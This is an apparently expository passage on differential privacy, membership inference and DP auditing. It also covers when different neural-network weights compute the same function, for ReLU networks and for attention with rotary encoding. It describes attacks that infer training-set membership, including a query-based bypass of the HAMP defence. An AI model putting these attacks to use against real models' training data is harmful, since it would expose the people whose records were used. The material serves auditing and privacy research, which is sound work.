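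The noise in differential privacy therefore has to stay secret, like the key in a cipher. Someone who had the random seed and all the other records could run the training with and without the disputed record and see which run produced the owner's weights. A developer who wants a differential privacy guarantee can't publish the seed the way Donaghy and colleagues did for OPEN-1B.

### Why a guarantee for weights also covers outputs

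Anything computed from differentially private weights without going back to the data has the same guarantee. This property, called post-processing, follows directly from the definition. Let g be the function that turns weights into answers to an attacker's queries. The answers fall in a set A exactly when the weights fall in the set {θ : g(θ) ∈ A}. This is one of the sets S in the definition, so the inequality applies to it.

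A guarantee against a white-box attacker therefore protects equally well against someone with only query access, however many queries they send. It also holds if an employee leaks the weights or an attacker recovers them from the model's answers. An owner who relies on differential privacy does not need to keep the weights secret to protect the training data, but may have commercial reasons to do so.

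The reverse doesn't hold. A training procedure could copy a patient's record into the incoming weights of one hidden neuron and set that neuron's outgoing weights to zero. The neuron would have no effect on the outputs, so no query could reveal the record, but anyone who opened the weights file could read it. Even an attacker who recovered a functionally equivalent network from the outputs would not obtain the record.

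Defences that only disguise the outputs are also weak in practice. One called HAMP trains the network to be less confident, then replaces its scores with those it gave to random noise, rearranged to keep the classes in their original order. The attacker still sees the right label but learns nothing from the scores. Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD*, repeated an earlier attack on HAMP that ignores the scores. For each image, the attacker sends 18 shifted or mirrored versions and notes which ones the network labels correctly. This identified 28.5% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, on images deliberately mislabelled before training. An attacker with the weights could get the undisguised scores by running the network without the replacement step.

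### Whether weights reveal more about membership than outputs do

Post-processing implies that the weights reveal at least as much as the outputs. The patient record in the unused neuron shows that they can reveal more, but nobody hides records on purpose in ordinary training. In 2019, Sablayrolles and colleagues seemed to settle the question for membership inference by deriving that, under their assumptions, an attacker who can compute a record's loss gains nothing from also having the weights.

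Their main assumption is about how likely training is to end at any particular weights θ:

Pr(θ | data) ∝ exp(−(1/T) Σᵢ mᵢ ℓ(θ, zᵢ))

Here ℓ(θ, zᵢ) is the loss on record zᵢ, and mᵢ is 1 if the record was in the training data and 0 if it wasn't. The temperature T describes how random training is. Under this formula, weights with a lower total loss on the training data are more likely.

Suppose the attacker wants to know about record z₁ and already knows which other records were members. If z₁ was a member, the formula contains the factor exp(−ℓ(θ, z₁)/T), and otherwise it doesn't. All the other factors that depend on θ are the same in both cases and cancel when the attacker compares them. Bayes' rule then gives

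Pr(z₁ was a member) = σ((τ − ℓ(θ, z₁))/T + ln(λ/(1 − λ))),

where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^−u) and λ is the attacker's starting probability. The threshold τ is roughly the loss that networks trained without z₁ usually have on it. For example, if τ = 1.2, the target's loss is 0.2 and T = 0.5, an attacker who started at 50% should now be 88% sure that z₁ was a member. An attacker who doesn't know the other members has to average over the possibilities.

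This formula depends on the weights only through ℓ(θ, z₁), which the attacker can calculate from the score for the correct label. A service that returned only hard labels would withhold that score. The attacker also needs a good estimate of τ, which is hard to calculate exactly. Shadow models can supply one, so knowing the design still helps the attacker even if knowing the weights does not.

Suri and colleagues object that ordinary training doesn't follow the assumed formula. The formula fits a method that adds carefully chosen noise and gradually shrinks its step size to zero. Standard stochastic gradient descent stops after a finite number of steps, and its step size doesn't shrink to zero. Its final weights depend on both the loss and the shape of the loss around them.

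They used newer theory about stochastic gradient descent to derive a different test. This theory makes its own assumptions: that the loss near the final weights is shaped like a bowl, that training has settled into random movement around the bottom, and that removing one record changes neither the bowl's shape nor its lowest value. The test still uses the record's loss, but adds terms that measure how strongly the record pulls on the weights and how well that pull agrees with the pull of the other data. Calculating these terms requires gradients and the Hessian (a matrix that describes how the loss curves in every direction), so the attacker needs the weights, as well as training settings such as the learning rate.

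Suri and colleagues turned the test into an attack, IHA, and compared it with LiRA, which uses only the model's outputs. For each kind of data, they trained 128 small models, each on a random half of the records.

| Data | False-positive rate | Members caught by LiRA (outputs) | Members caught by IHA (weights) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping records | 1% | 4.70% | 13.69% |
| Shopping records | 0.1% | 0.98% | 7.52% |
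| Digits, odd or even | 1% | 2.77% | 2.61% |
| Digits, odd or even | 0.1% | 0.63% | 0.51% |
| Clothing images | 1% | 2.98% | 4.06% |
| Clothing images | 0.1% | 0.63% | 0.89% |

The weights seem to help a great deal on shopping records, slightly on clothing and not at all on digits. But the comparison is uneven, because IHA's attacker also knows every other record in the training data. To separate the two advantages, Suri and colleagues gave the same knowledge to attackers who saw only the model's outputs. They scored each attack by how often it ranks a random member above a random non-member, so guessing would score 0.5. On a smaller set of shopping records, IHA scored 0.791, and the better of the two output-only attacks with this knowledge scored 0.737.

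This suggests that the weights contribute something, but the evidence isn't decisive. Ordinary LiRA, without knowledge of the other records, scored 0.767, while a version with that knowledge scored only 0.633. Extra knowledge can't hurt an attacker who uses it well, so the informed attacks on outputs were evidently far from the best possible. A better attack on outputs might close the gap.

IHA is also impractical for a thief. Suri and colleagues report that it performs much worse when the attacker doesn't know the other training records, and they recommend it for auditors who work with the owner's permission. It is hard to use on large models because the Hessian has one entry for each pair of weights. This is manageable for their networks of up to a few dozen hidden neurons, but OPEN-1B's Hessian would have more than 10¹⁸ entries. An approximation that avoids storing the matrix worked almost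 as well in their tests, but it still takes considerable time for each record.

Researchers still disagreed in 2026 about how much access to the weights helps membership inference. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks* (2026) tests only black-box attacks, partly on the grounds that the 2019 result makes them nearly as effective as white-box ones. *LeakBoost* (2026) describes white-box attacks as typically getting stronger signals. The general claim that weights can't help is no longer tenable for ordinary training, which doesn't satisfy an assumption the claim depends on. It is still uncertain whether weights help a realistic attacker much. One practical obstacle to comparing the weights of different networks is that matching neurons may be in different positions.

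### Measuring leakage at different levels of access

A differential privacy proof sets an upper limit on leakage. Researchers look for a lower limit by carrying out attacks, which they call auditing. The auditor picks an unusual record, known as a canary, such as a blank or mislabelled image, and trains many models with it and many without. An attacker then tries to tell the two groups apart. Rearranging the earlier inequality shows how large ε must be to allow the attacker's success:

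ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ)/FPR)

An attacker who identifies 20% of members with a 1% false-positive rate shows that ε is at least ln 20, or about 3. If the developer had claimed ε = 2, the proof or the code would have to contain a mistake. In *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, Nasr and colleagues used a more precise audit to find programming errors that earlier audits had missed.

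Large values of ε are difficult to establish because the auditor has to allow for chance. Suppose the attacker makes no mistakes on 200 models with the canary and 200 without. At 95% confidence, the true error rates could still be about 1.5%, so the auditor can conclude only that ε is at least about 4. Modi and colleagues used 400 models in this way. Like several earlier auditors, they extrapolated to higher values by assuming that the error rates follow the pattern of bell-shaped noise. They warn that such shortcuts can overstate the measured ε and aren't always formally valid.

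Auditors also use "white-box" differently. In *Beyond Membership* (2025), for instance, a white-box attacker sees the intermediate models during training, which is considerably more than the final weights. An attacker who sees only the final weights is in the "hidden-state" setting.

When the attacker sees every intermediate model, the measured leakage can match the proved limit. Nasr and colleagues showed this in 2021 for a handwritten-digit network with a proved ε of 2. Their strongest attacker also chose the whole training set and inserted gradients. Proving a lower ε for DP-SGD therefore requires restricting what the attacker can do. The 2023 paper obtained close matches on ordinary datasets too, still with access to every step. The audit needed only two training runs instead of thousands because it used the known distribution of the noise.

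Experts disagree about how close the measured ε comes to the proved ε when the attacker sees only the final weights. Nasr and colleagues found in 2021 that the final model was almost as useful to the attacker as all the earlier ones together. A more recent audit by Cebere and colleagues let the attacker insert gradients but see only the final model. Modi and colleagues include it among the nearly tight audits, meaning those where the two values are close. Annamalai, Balle and colleagues say in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* (2025) that it was not tight. The disagreement may be partly about words, since Modi and colleagues give a measured value within 30% of the proved one as an example of nearly tight, while Annamalai and colleagues want the two to agree.

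Attackers who see only a model's outputs usually achieve less, but the results vary widely. Annamalai and De Cristofaro (2024), in *Nearly Tight Black-Box Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, got much closer to the proved value than earlier audits of this kind by choosing the worst possible starting weights. This choice is allowed because the proof for DP-SGD holds for any starting weights. Modi and colleagues used ordinary starting weights and measured the final model's loss on several kinds of canary.

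| What the attacker sees | Conditions | Proved ε | Measured ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every intermediate model | Attacker chooses the data and gradients; digits (Nasr and colleagues, 2021) | 2 | about 2 |
| Every intermediate model | Best audit from a single training run (Annamalai and colleagues) | 8 | about 4.5 |
| Outputs only | Chosen starting weights, 1,000 records (Annamalai and De Cristofaro) | 10 | 7.21 (digits), 6.95 (photographs) |
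| Outputs only | Chosen starting weights, full datasets (Annamalai and De Cristofaro) | 10 | 6.48 (digits), 4.96 (photographs) |
| Outputs only | Ordinary starting weights (Modi and colleagues) | 10 | 2.45 to 3.46 (digits), 0.47 to 2.93 (photographs) |

The rows differ in more than the attacker's access, so they don't show how much protection comes from hiding the weights. Some of the largest differences are between attackers who all see only outputs. The attacker's control over things like the starting weights seems to matter at least as much as what the attacker can see. The kind of model matters too. Annamalai and colleagues mention one audit from outputs that matched the proved value, but only for logistic regression, a model with no hidden layers.

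A low measurement can also mean that the attack was poor. Modi and colleagues illustrate this with their own defence, which regularly discards the records with the largest gradients in each class during training, up to about a tenth of the data. This tends to remove canaries before the network memorises them. With this filter, the measured ε in the same six tests fell to between 0 and 0.69, while the proved ε stayed at 10. They acknowledge that either the filter really reduces the leakage or existing audits fail to detect it.

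### Whether the strongest attacker is realistic

Few real attackers know all the training records but one, see every intermediate model and insert gradients of their choice. Protecting against such an attacker also makes models less accurate. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, Modi and colleagues cite a best accuracy of 60% for private training with ε at about 1, compared with over 99% without privacy. Getting above 80% required an ε of about 8. If developers could safely assume a weaker attacker, they could add less noise and train more accurate models.

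The proofs assume that the attacker sees the intermediate models because the only known way to analyse DP-SGD for deep networks is to add up the leakage from each step, as Nasr and colleagues explained in 2021. Nobody chose these assumptions for their realism. For convex models, whose loss has a single valley, mathematicians can analyse the final weights directly and prove a much stronger guarantee. Researchers would use a similar proof for deep networks if they had one.

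Some attackers do have this access. In federated learning, many participants train a model together without pooling their data. Each participant receives the intermediate models and sends back updates, so a dishonest one can watch the training and insert gradients. Modi and colleagues point out that an owner who trains privately can prevent both by calculating all the gradients in-house and publishing only the finished model.

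Assuming that the attacker knows the other records is easier to justify, because nobody can foresee what an attacker will find out. Earlier privacy definitions depended more on the particular dataset. For example, k-anonymity treats a record as private if there are at least k similar ones. Nasr and colleagues note in the 2021 paper that such definitions often fail for records with many features, letting attackers uncover sensitive information. Differential privacy avoids this by making no assumption about the dataset or what the attacker knows of it.

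Many developers accept a large ε and hope that real attackers will do much worse than the proof allows. Audits based on outputs give them some support, but a measured ε holds only for the attacks that the auditors tried. A developer who proves ε = 10 has ruled out very little, since e¹⁰ is about 22,000. Any further protection must come from the attacker's limited access and skill, so this developer still relies partly on keeping the weights and the intermediate models secret.

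## When different weights compute the same function

A network's outputs don't always determine its weights, because different weights sometimes compute the same function. Mathematicians know when this happens in ReLU networks with one hidden layer, and have partial answers for deeper networks and for the attention layers in language models.

### Swapping and scaling neurons

The following network has the same shape as the earlier toy network but different weights:

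h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂ + 1)

h₂ = ReLU(2x₁ + x₂)

f(x) = 3h₁ − h₂

For the input (2, 1), h₁ is 2 − 2 + 1 = 1 and h₂ is 4 + 1 = 5, so the output is 3 − 5 = −2.

Suppose the owner swaps the two hidden neurons, moving each one's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weight together. The output is now −5 + 3, which is still −2, because the order of a sum doesn't matter. Reordering the neurons of a hidden layer, along with their connections, leaves the function unchanged. This property is called permutation symmetry.

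Suppose the owner also doubles the incoming weights and bias of h₁ and halves its outgoing weight. The neuron then computes ReLU(2x₁ − 4x₂ + 2), which is 2 for the input (2, 1), and the output layer multiplies this by 1.5 instead of 3. The neuron still contributes 3, so the output is still −2. Because ReLU(cz) = c · ReLU(z) for any c > 0, multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by c and dividing its outgoing weights by c leaves the function unchanged on every input. This property is called scaling symmetry.

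| Version | Upper neuron | Lower neuron | f(2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 · ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂ + 1) | −1 · ReLU(2x₁ + x₂) | 3 − 5 = −2 |
| Swapped | −1 · ReLU(2x₁ + x₂) | 3 · ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂ + 1) | −5 + 3 = −2 |
| Swapped and scaled | −1 · ReLU(2x₁ + x₂) | 1.5 · ReLU(2x₁ − 4x₂ + 2) | −5 + 3 = −2 |

The factor c has to be positive. With c = −1, the neuron would compute ReLU(−x₁ + 2x₂ − 1), which is zero for the input (2, 1), and the output would be −5.

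Networks that use tanh instead of ReLU have a different symmetry. The function tanh is a smooth S-shaped curve between −1 and 1, and tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). If the owner reverses the signs of a neuron's incoming weights and bias, the neuron's output changes sign, and reversing the signs of its outgoing weights cancels that change. If the toy network used tanh, its output for (2, 1) would be 3 tanh(1) − tanh(5), or about 1.28. Reversing the signs for the upper neuron gives −3 tanh(−1) − tanh(5), which is the same. Doubling and halving would change the output to 1.5 tanh(2) − tanh(5), or about 0.45.

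If the toy network used tanh, it would have eight equivalent sets of weights of this kind, because there are two orders for the neurons and four choices of sign for each order. The ReLU version has infinitely many, because c can be any positive number for each neuron.

### What identifiable means

A symmetry is a way of changing weights that always produces functionally equivalent ones. For a ReLU network with one hidden layer, f(x) = A₂ ReLU(A₁x + b₁) + b₂, one can write permutation and scaling together as

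A₁′ = PDA₁, b₁′ = PDb₁, A₂′ = A₂D⁻¹P⁻¹, b₂′ = b₂

where the diagonal matrix D holds one positive factor for each hidden neuron and P puts the neurons in a new order. In deeper networks, the owner can choose a separate D and P for every hidden layer.

*An Embedding of ReLU Networks and an Analysis of Their Identifiability* (Stock and Gribonval, 2021) defines identifiability relative to a set Θ of weights the network might have and a set X of inputs for which the outputs are known. The weights θ are identifiable up to permutation and scaling if every θ′ in Θ that gives the same outputs as θ on all of X is a permuted and scaled version of θ.

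Two networks can compute the same function for one choice of X but not for another. Suppose the toy network accepts only inputs with x₁ between 2 and 3 and x₂ between 0 and 1. Both neurons are then always on, so the network computes x₁ − 7x₂ + 3. The network 3 · ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂ + 2) − ReLU(2x₁ + x₂ + 3) computes the same formula on those inputs, although it isn't a permuted or scaled version of the original. But at (0, −1), which is outside this range, the original gives 9 and the other gives 10.

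The choice of Θ matters too. Stock and Gribonval give the example of a network with one input that returns its input unchanged:

x = ReLU(x − t) − ReLU(t − x) + t

This is true for every t, so nobody can determine t from the outputs. But if every network in Θ has an output bias of zero, t must be zero and the weights are identifiable. Someone who knows more about the architecture therefore has fewer possible sets of weights to distinguish, which is another reason to assume that an attacker knows the architecture.

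### When one hidden layer has no other symmetries

The toy network's output bends along two lines, x₁ − 2x₂ + 1 = 0 and 2x₁ + x₂ = 0, where its neurons switch on or off. Crossing the first line to the side where h₁ is on adds 3 × (1, −2) = (3, −6) to the output's slope. Someone who knew the output everywhere could find this line and measure the change. They would then know the product of the neuron's outgoing and incoming weights, but not how it divides between them, because scaling can change that division without changing the output.

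The bend alone also doesn't show which side of it the neuron is active on. Since ReLU(z) = ReLU(−z) + z, a neuron active only on the opposite side makes the same bend, and the two outputs differ by a linear function. The slope of the rest of the output can reveal the correct side. Reversing h₁ would change the slope everywhere by (−3, 6), reversing h₂ by (2, 1), and reversing both by (−1, 7). None of these changes is zero, so an observer could distinguish each of the three alternatives from the original.

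This argument can fail in two ways. In one, two neurons have proportional incoming weights and biases, so they switch at the same inputs. Stock and Gribonval call such neurons twins. If h₂ were an exact copy of h₁, the output would be 3h₁ − h₁ = 2h₁, and 5h₁ − 3h₁ would give the same result, so only the sum of the outgoing weights would matter.

The other is that reversing some group of neurons leaves the slope unchanged. In that case the reversal changes the output by at most a constant, which the output bias can absorb. Their example is

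ReLU(−x) + ReLU(x − 1) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(1 − x) − 1

The networks ReLU(−x) + ReLU(x − 1) and ReLU(x) + ReLU(1 − x) − 1 compute the same function, which falls to zero at x = 0, stays there until x = 1 and then rises. The second network reverses both neurons of the first by flipping the signs of their input weights and biases, and its output bias is −1 instead of 0. Permutation and scaling don't change the output bias, so they can't turn one network into the other. Weights are irreducible if no group of neurons can be reversed in this way without changing the function.

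Stock and Gribonval proved that the weights of a network with one hidden layer are identifiable up to permutation and scaling from some bounded set of inputs exactly when the network has no twins and the weights are irreducible. The toy network meets both conditions because (1, −2, 1) and (2, 1, 0) are not proportional and none of the three reversals leaves the slope unchanged. Its outputs therefore determine its weights except for the order and scale of the neurons.

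Most networks with one hidden layer have neither twins nor reducible weights, because both require some of the parameters to satisfy an exact equation, and a random draw from a continuous distribution has zero probability of doing that. The function determines even the number of hidden neurons, as long as the network being compared has no twins and no neurons whose incoming or outgoing weights are all zero.

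### Theorems about deeper networks

In 1994, Charles Fefferman showed that if two deep tanh networks compute the same function and satisfy a few generic conditions (ones that only exceptional weights fail), they have the same architecture and the same weights up to permutation and sign reversal. Bona-Pellissier, Bachoc and Malgouyres (2023) summarise this result in *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network*.

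Deep ReLU networks are harder to analyse because a neuron that is off contributes nothing to the output. Each neuron's critical points still form a boundary. This boundary is straight for a neuron in the first hidden layer, like the two lines of the toy network. For a neuron in a later layer, it can bend where an earlier neuron switches, because the later neuron's input changes slope there.

Rolnick and Körding (2019) proved in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* that a neuron's boundary bends exactly where it crosses the boundary of a neuron in an earlier layer, except in cases that almost surely don't occur with random weights. The boundaries therefore reveal the network's structure. Where two boundaries cross, the one that bends belongs to the neuron in the later layer. If neither bends, the two neurons are in the same layer. The straight boundaries give the weights of the first hidden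 layer, and the size of each bend gives the weight that connects the two neurons.

Their theorem has two main conditions. The boundaries of every pair of connected neurons must cross somewhere, and the output must follow a different linear formula on each side of every boundary. If a fully connected network with layers of any width meets both conditions, the boundaries determine its architecture and the weights and biases of its hidden layers, up to permutation and scaling.

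Bona-Pellissier and colleagues consider it a strong requirement that all these boundaries cross, and give a small network that violates it:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁), h₂ = ReLU(x₂)

k₁ = ReLU(h₁ − h₂ − 1), k₂ = ReLU(−h₁ + 2h₂ + 2)

f(x) = k₁ + k₂

The boundary of h₁ is the line x₁ = 0, but k₁ can be on only when x₁ is greater than 1, so their boundaries never meet. The theorem of Bona-Pellissier and colleagues covers this network. It has four conditions:

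- In each hidden layer, no neuron's incoming weights are a combination of the other neurons' incoming weights. A layer therefore can't have more neurons than the layer before it.
- Every neuron switches somewhere within the region of known inputs.
- Whenever a neuron switches, the later layers pass the effect on to the output.
- The boundaries of later neurons never join up into a complete straight boundary, which one could mistake for that of a neuron in the first hidden layer.

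Networks with two hidden layers of one neuron each show why the last condition is needed. The functions −ReLU(1 − ReLU(x)) and ReLU(1 − ReLU(1 − x)) − 1 are equal everywhere and bend at x = 0 and x = 1. The first layer produces the bend at 0 in the first network and the bend at 1 in the second. With a single input, every boundary is a point, so the function doesn't reveal which layer produced which bend.

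If two networks with the same layer sizes both meet the four conditions and give the same outputs throughout the region, their weights are the same up to permutation and scaling. The region can be small, but agreement on a finite list of inputs is not enough for this theorem. The theorem also does not rule out other weights that violate the conditions and compute the same function.

In *Functional vs. parametric equivalence of ReLU networks* (2020), Phuong and Lampert asked instead whether an architecture has any weights for which permutation and scaling are the only symmetries. Bona-Pellissier and colleagues report that such weights were shown to exist for every fully connected ReLU architecture whose layers never get wider, even if the outputs are known only on a small open region. This result again assumes that the competing weights satisfy a generic condition.

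*Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks* (Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick, 2023) proves a similar result for architectures in which no hidden layer is narrower than the input. Neither result covers a network with 10 inputs and hidden layers of 20, 5 and 5 neurons, which widens and then becomes narrower than its input. Grigsby and colleagues left the question open for such architectures.

| Result | Networks covered | Conditions on the weights | Known outputs |
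|---|---|---|---|
| Fefferman | Deep tanh | A few generic conditions | All inputs |
| Rolnick and Körding | Deep ReLU, any widths | Boundaries of connected neurons cross; every switch is visible | All inputs |
| Phuong and Lampert | Deep ReLU, layers never widen | Holds for some weights | An open region |
| Bona-Pellissier and colleagues | Deep ReLU, layers never widen | The four conditions above, for both networks | A region that every neuron's boundary enters |
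| Grigsby and colleagues | Deep ReLU, no hidden layer narrower than the input | Holds for some weights | All inputs |

In both results, "some weights" means a set of positive measure, so randomly drawn weights have some chance of being identifiable. That chance could be small, and the theorems don't give its size.

### Hidden symmetries

The weights of a deep ReLU network can also have symmetries other than permutation and scaling. Grigsby and colleagues call these hidden symmetries and describe four ways they can arise. Unlike twin neurons, which are rare accidents, hidden symmetries occur for a set of weights with positive measure in networks with two or more hidden layers.

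A neuron may output zero for every input. For example, suppose a neuron in the second hidden layer computes ReLU(−h₁ − 2h₂ − 1), where h₁ and h₂ are outputs of earlier ReLUs. Since h₁ and h₂ are never negative, the neuron always outputs zero. The owner can therefore change these two weights and the bias slightly, and the neuron's outgoing weights by any amount, without affecting the function.

Two neurons in adjacent layers may never be on together. Consider a network with one input:

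h₁ = ReLU(x − 1), h₂ = ReLU(−x), k = ReLU(h₂ − v·h₁ − 1)

Neuron k is on only when x is below −1, and then h₁ is zero, so v multiplies zero. When h₁ is on, k is off for any positive v. Every positive v gives the same function, so the outputs reveal nothing about v except that it is positive.

A later neuron can cancel the effect of an earlier one. Bona-Pellissier and colleagues give the example ReLU(ReLU(x + a) − 1 − a), which equals ReLU(x − 1) for every positive a. The inner neuron switches on at x = −a, but the outer neuron stays off until x reaches 1. Changing a moves the inner neuron's bend without changing the network's output, so an outside observer can't detect it.

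Finally, a hidden layer's outputs may satisfy a linear equation whenever a neuron in the next layer is on. If that equation is h₁ = 2h₂, adding any small multiple of h₁ − 2h₂ to the neuron's weighted sum leaves the sum unchanged while the neuron is on. This changes two of the neuron's weights but not its output, provided the neuron stays off wherever it was off before.

### How common hidden symmetries are

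Checking all of a network's boundaries for hidden symmetries takes too much computation, so Grigsby and colleagues measured a related quantity, the functional dimension. This is the number of independent ways in which small changes to the weights can change the function. The toy network has nine parameters, including its output bias of zero, but scaling either of its two hidden neurons leaves the function unchanged, so its functional dimension is 9 − 2 = 7. If a network's functional dimension is lower than its number of parameters minus its number of hidden neurons, its weights can change in ways other than scaling without changing the function.

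To estimate the dimension, the researchers fed a network random inputs, computed the gradient of the output with respect to all the weights at each input, and counted how many of these gradients were linearly independent. They used 100 times as many inputs as the largest possible dimension. One of their smaller architectures had five inputs, three hidden layers of five neurons and one output without a bias. It had 95 parameters and 15 hidden neurons, so the largest possible dimension was 95 − 15 = 80 and the estimate used 8,000 inputs.

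They generated 5,000 networks for each architecture, drawing the weights from the distribution that engineers commonly use to start training. In one set of experiments, the number of inputs equalled the width of the hidden layers. These are the shares of networks that reached the maximum:

| Hidden layers | Width 5 | Width 10 | Width 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 48% | 66% |
| 5 | 1% | 3% | 5% |

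Hidden symmetries became much more common with depth and less common as the width and the number of inputs grew together. When the researchers kept five inputs and widened only the hidden layers, the share of networks without hidden symmetries fell slightly, so width alone doesn't remove these symmetries.

They suggest that greater depth makes the activity of individual neurons more variable, so more neurons stay off or erase the effect of earlier ones. More inputs make the boundaries of neighbouring neurons more likely to cross. But they don't yet know which mechanism dominates. In several architectures, the measured dimensions clustered at values one layer width apart. A neuron that never switches on should lower the dimension by twice the width, and a pair that is never on together should lower it by one, so neither explains the pattern.

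The estimates can overstate or understate the ambiguity in a network's weights. A sample of inputs can miss a region where some weight matters, which makes the functional dimension look too low, although using different numbers of inputs did not change the conclusions. A network at the maximum dimension may also have an equivalent that small changes to its weights can't reach. For example, the reversed pair ReLU(−x) + ReLU(x − 1) computes the same function as ReLU(x) + ReLU(1 − x) − 1, but no small change turns one into the other, so the functional dimension doesn't reflect this ambiguity.

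These networks were also very small and untrained. Training might make inactive neurons active or create more inactive ones, a question Grigsby and colleagues left for later work. Their results still show that identifiability is not a safe default assumption for deep ReLU networks.

### Symmetries of attention

Language models are transformers, networks in which attention layers let each position in a text draw on information from other positions. The layer receives a row of d numbers for each token. It contains several heads, and each head has four matrices: W^Q, W^K, W^V and W^O. For a token x, the head computes a query xW^Q, a key xW^K and a value xW^V, each with d_h numbers. It then takes three steps:

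1. It scores how relevant position n is to position m by multiplying the query of m with the key of n, entry by entry, and adding up the results.
2. It applies softmax to the scores for position m, which turns them into shares that add up to 1.
3. It averages the values of all positions according to these shares, and uses W^O to turn the average back into d numbers.

The layer adds up the results of its heads, so their order doesn't matter. This is the equivalent of permuting hidden neurons. But attention has much more freedom than scaling allows. The score is

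(x_m W^Q)(x_n W^K)ᵀ = x_m W^Q (W^K)ᵀ x_nᵀ

so the query and key matrices affect it only through their product W^Q(W^K)ᵀ. Let M be any invertible matrix with d_h rows and columns. If the owner replaces W^Q with W^Q M and W^K with W^K(M⁻¹)ᵀ, then M and M⁻¹ meet in the middle of the product and cancel.

For example, let d_h = 2, and suppose one token has the query (1, 2) and another has the key (1, 1). Their score is 1 × 1 + 2 × 1 = 3. Take

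```
M = 1  1
    0  1
```

The query becomes (1, 3) and the key becomes (0, 1), so the score is 0 + 3 = 3 again. The value and output matrices also affect the output only through their product, so the owner can insert another invertible matrix between them, along with its inverse. If d_h is 128, the owner can freely choose the 128² = 16,384 entries of each such invertible matrix, whereas a ReLU neuron has only one scaling factor.

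*Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) restates a 2025 theorem that, under two conditions, the only symmetries of an attention layer are reordering the heads and inserting invertible matrices. All four matrices of every head must have rank d_h, the highest possible, and no two heads may have the same product W^Q(W^K)ᵀ. If two layers meet these conditions and give the same outputs for all sequences, they have the same number of heads and differ only by these symmetries. Random weights almost surely meet both conditions.

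### How rotary position encoding removes freedom

Attention as described so far ignores word order, so transformers need some way to encode position. The original transformer added a fixed list of numbers to each token, with a different list for each position. Tran and colleagues point out that this only shifts the layer's inputs, so the symmetries stay the same.

Many newer models use rotary position encoding instead. This splits each query and key into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position, at a different speed for each pair. The score then depends on the distance between the tokens:

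x_m W^Q R_{m−n} (W^K)ᵀ x_nᵀ

where R_{m−n} performs the rotations for a distance of m − n. Inserting M and its inverse now gives M R_{m−n} M⁻¹ in the middle, which equals R_{m−n} only if M commutes with the rotation.

The matrix M from the example made no difference without rotary encoding, but it changes the output when rotary encoding is used. Suppose the distance between the two tokens corresponds to a quarter turn, which changes a query (a, b) into (b, −a). The original query (1, 2) becomes (2, −1), and its score with the key (1, 1) is 2 − 1 = 1. With M inserted, the query (1, 3) becomes (3, −1), and its score with the key (0, 1) is −1.

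Some changes to the weights still leave the score the same. Doubling both numbers in the query and halving both in the key gives (4, −2) after the rotation, and a score with (½, ½) of 2 − 1 = 1. Rotating the pair by the same constant angle in both the query and the key also works, because rotations in a plane give the same result in either order. Tran and colleagues proved that scaling and rotating pairs in these ways, and reordering the heads, are the only changes to the query and key weights that preserve the function. The proof assumes matrices of full rank and heads whose scoring rules differ at some distance.

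Each pair of numbers therefore has two degrees of freedom, one for stretching and one for turning. There are d_h/2 pairs, so the degrees of freedom between query and key fall from d_h² to d_h, or from 16,384 to 128 when d_h = 128. The value and output matrices keep all their freedom because the rotation isn't applied between them.

These theorems cover only a single attention layer. A whole transformer can have further symmetries, because its layers all read from and write to a shared list of numbers for each token. Tran and colleagues cite work showing that, in models with RMSNorm, a common type of normalisation, the owner can rotate the coordinates of this list and adjust the layers to match without changing the model's output. They know of no complete account of the symmetries of a whole deep model.

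### Whether multi-head attention is identifiable

*Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues, 2026) proves that the weights of multi-head attention are not identifiable in general. This seems to contradict the theorem that almost all weights are identifiable up to symmetry.

The attacker sees a single number, computed at the last token of a sequence. A matrix W and a vector v describe each attention head. W combines the query and key matrices and determines how much attention each token gets, while v combines the value and output matrices. Using these products from the start removes the freedom to insert invertible matrices between the factors. With only one head, the outputs determine W and v as long as v is not zero. If v is zero, the head always outputs zero and W could be anything.

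The paper gives a counterexample for layers with several heads. If two heads have the same W, they assign the same shares to the tokens of every sequence, so their vectors affect the output only through their sum. If that sum is b, the vectors could be 0.3b and 0.7b in one layer, and 0.5b and 0.5b in another. The two layers compute the same function, even though reordering the heads can't turn one pair into the other.

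The other theorem rules out this case by requiring the heads to have different products W^Q(W^K)ᵀ. The two results are consistent because Bhattamishra and colleagues ask whether identifiability holds for every set of weights, while Tran and colleagues ask whether it holds for almost all of them. Heads with equal matrices make the weights ambiguous, as twin neurons do in a ReLU network, but random weights almost surely don't contain such heads.

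The two theorems also assume different outputs. Tran and colleagues consider the full output at every token, which gives an observer more information than the single number at the last token seen by Bhattamishra and colleagues' attacker. The theorem by Tran and colleagues therefore doesn't automatically apply to that attacker. Bhattamishra and colleagues do prove identifiability for their attacker, up to the order of the heads, if the heads occupy mutually orthogonal subspaces. This means roughly that each head responds to a separate part of the token's information, which is a much stronger requirement than having different matrices.

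Kim and Kim (2026), in *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries*, closed the gap. They merge all heads that have the same W, add up their vectors and discard any merged head whose vectors sum to zero. Suppose a layer has three heads:

| Head | Matrix | Vector |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | (1, 0) |
| 2 | A | (2, 1) |
| 3 | B | (0, 4) |

The merged version has two heads, one with the matrix A and the vector (3, 1), and one with B and (0, 4). Kim and Kim proved that two attention layers give the same number at the last token for every input if and only if their merged versions are the same, apart from the order of the heads. If the layers agree on all sequences of three tokens, they agree on every input. The result holds for all weights, including the exceptional ones, and does not require orthogonal subspaces.

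| | Bhattamishra and colleagues | Tran and colleagues | Kim and Kim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights considered | All | Almost all | All |
| Known output | One number at the last token | Full output at every token | One number at the last token |
| Heads with equal matrices | Allowed | Excluded | Merged |
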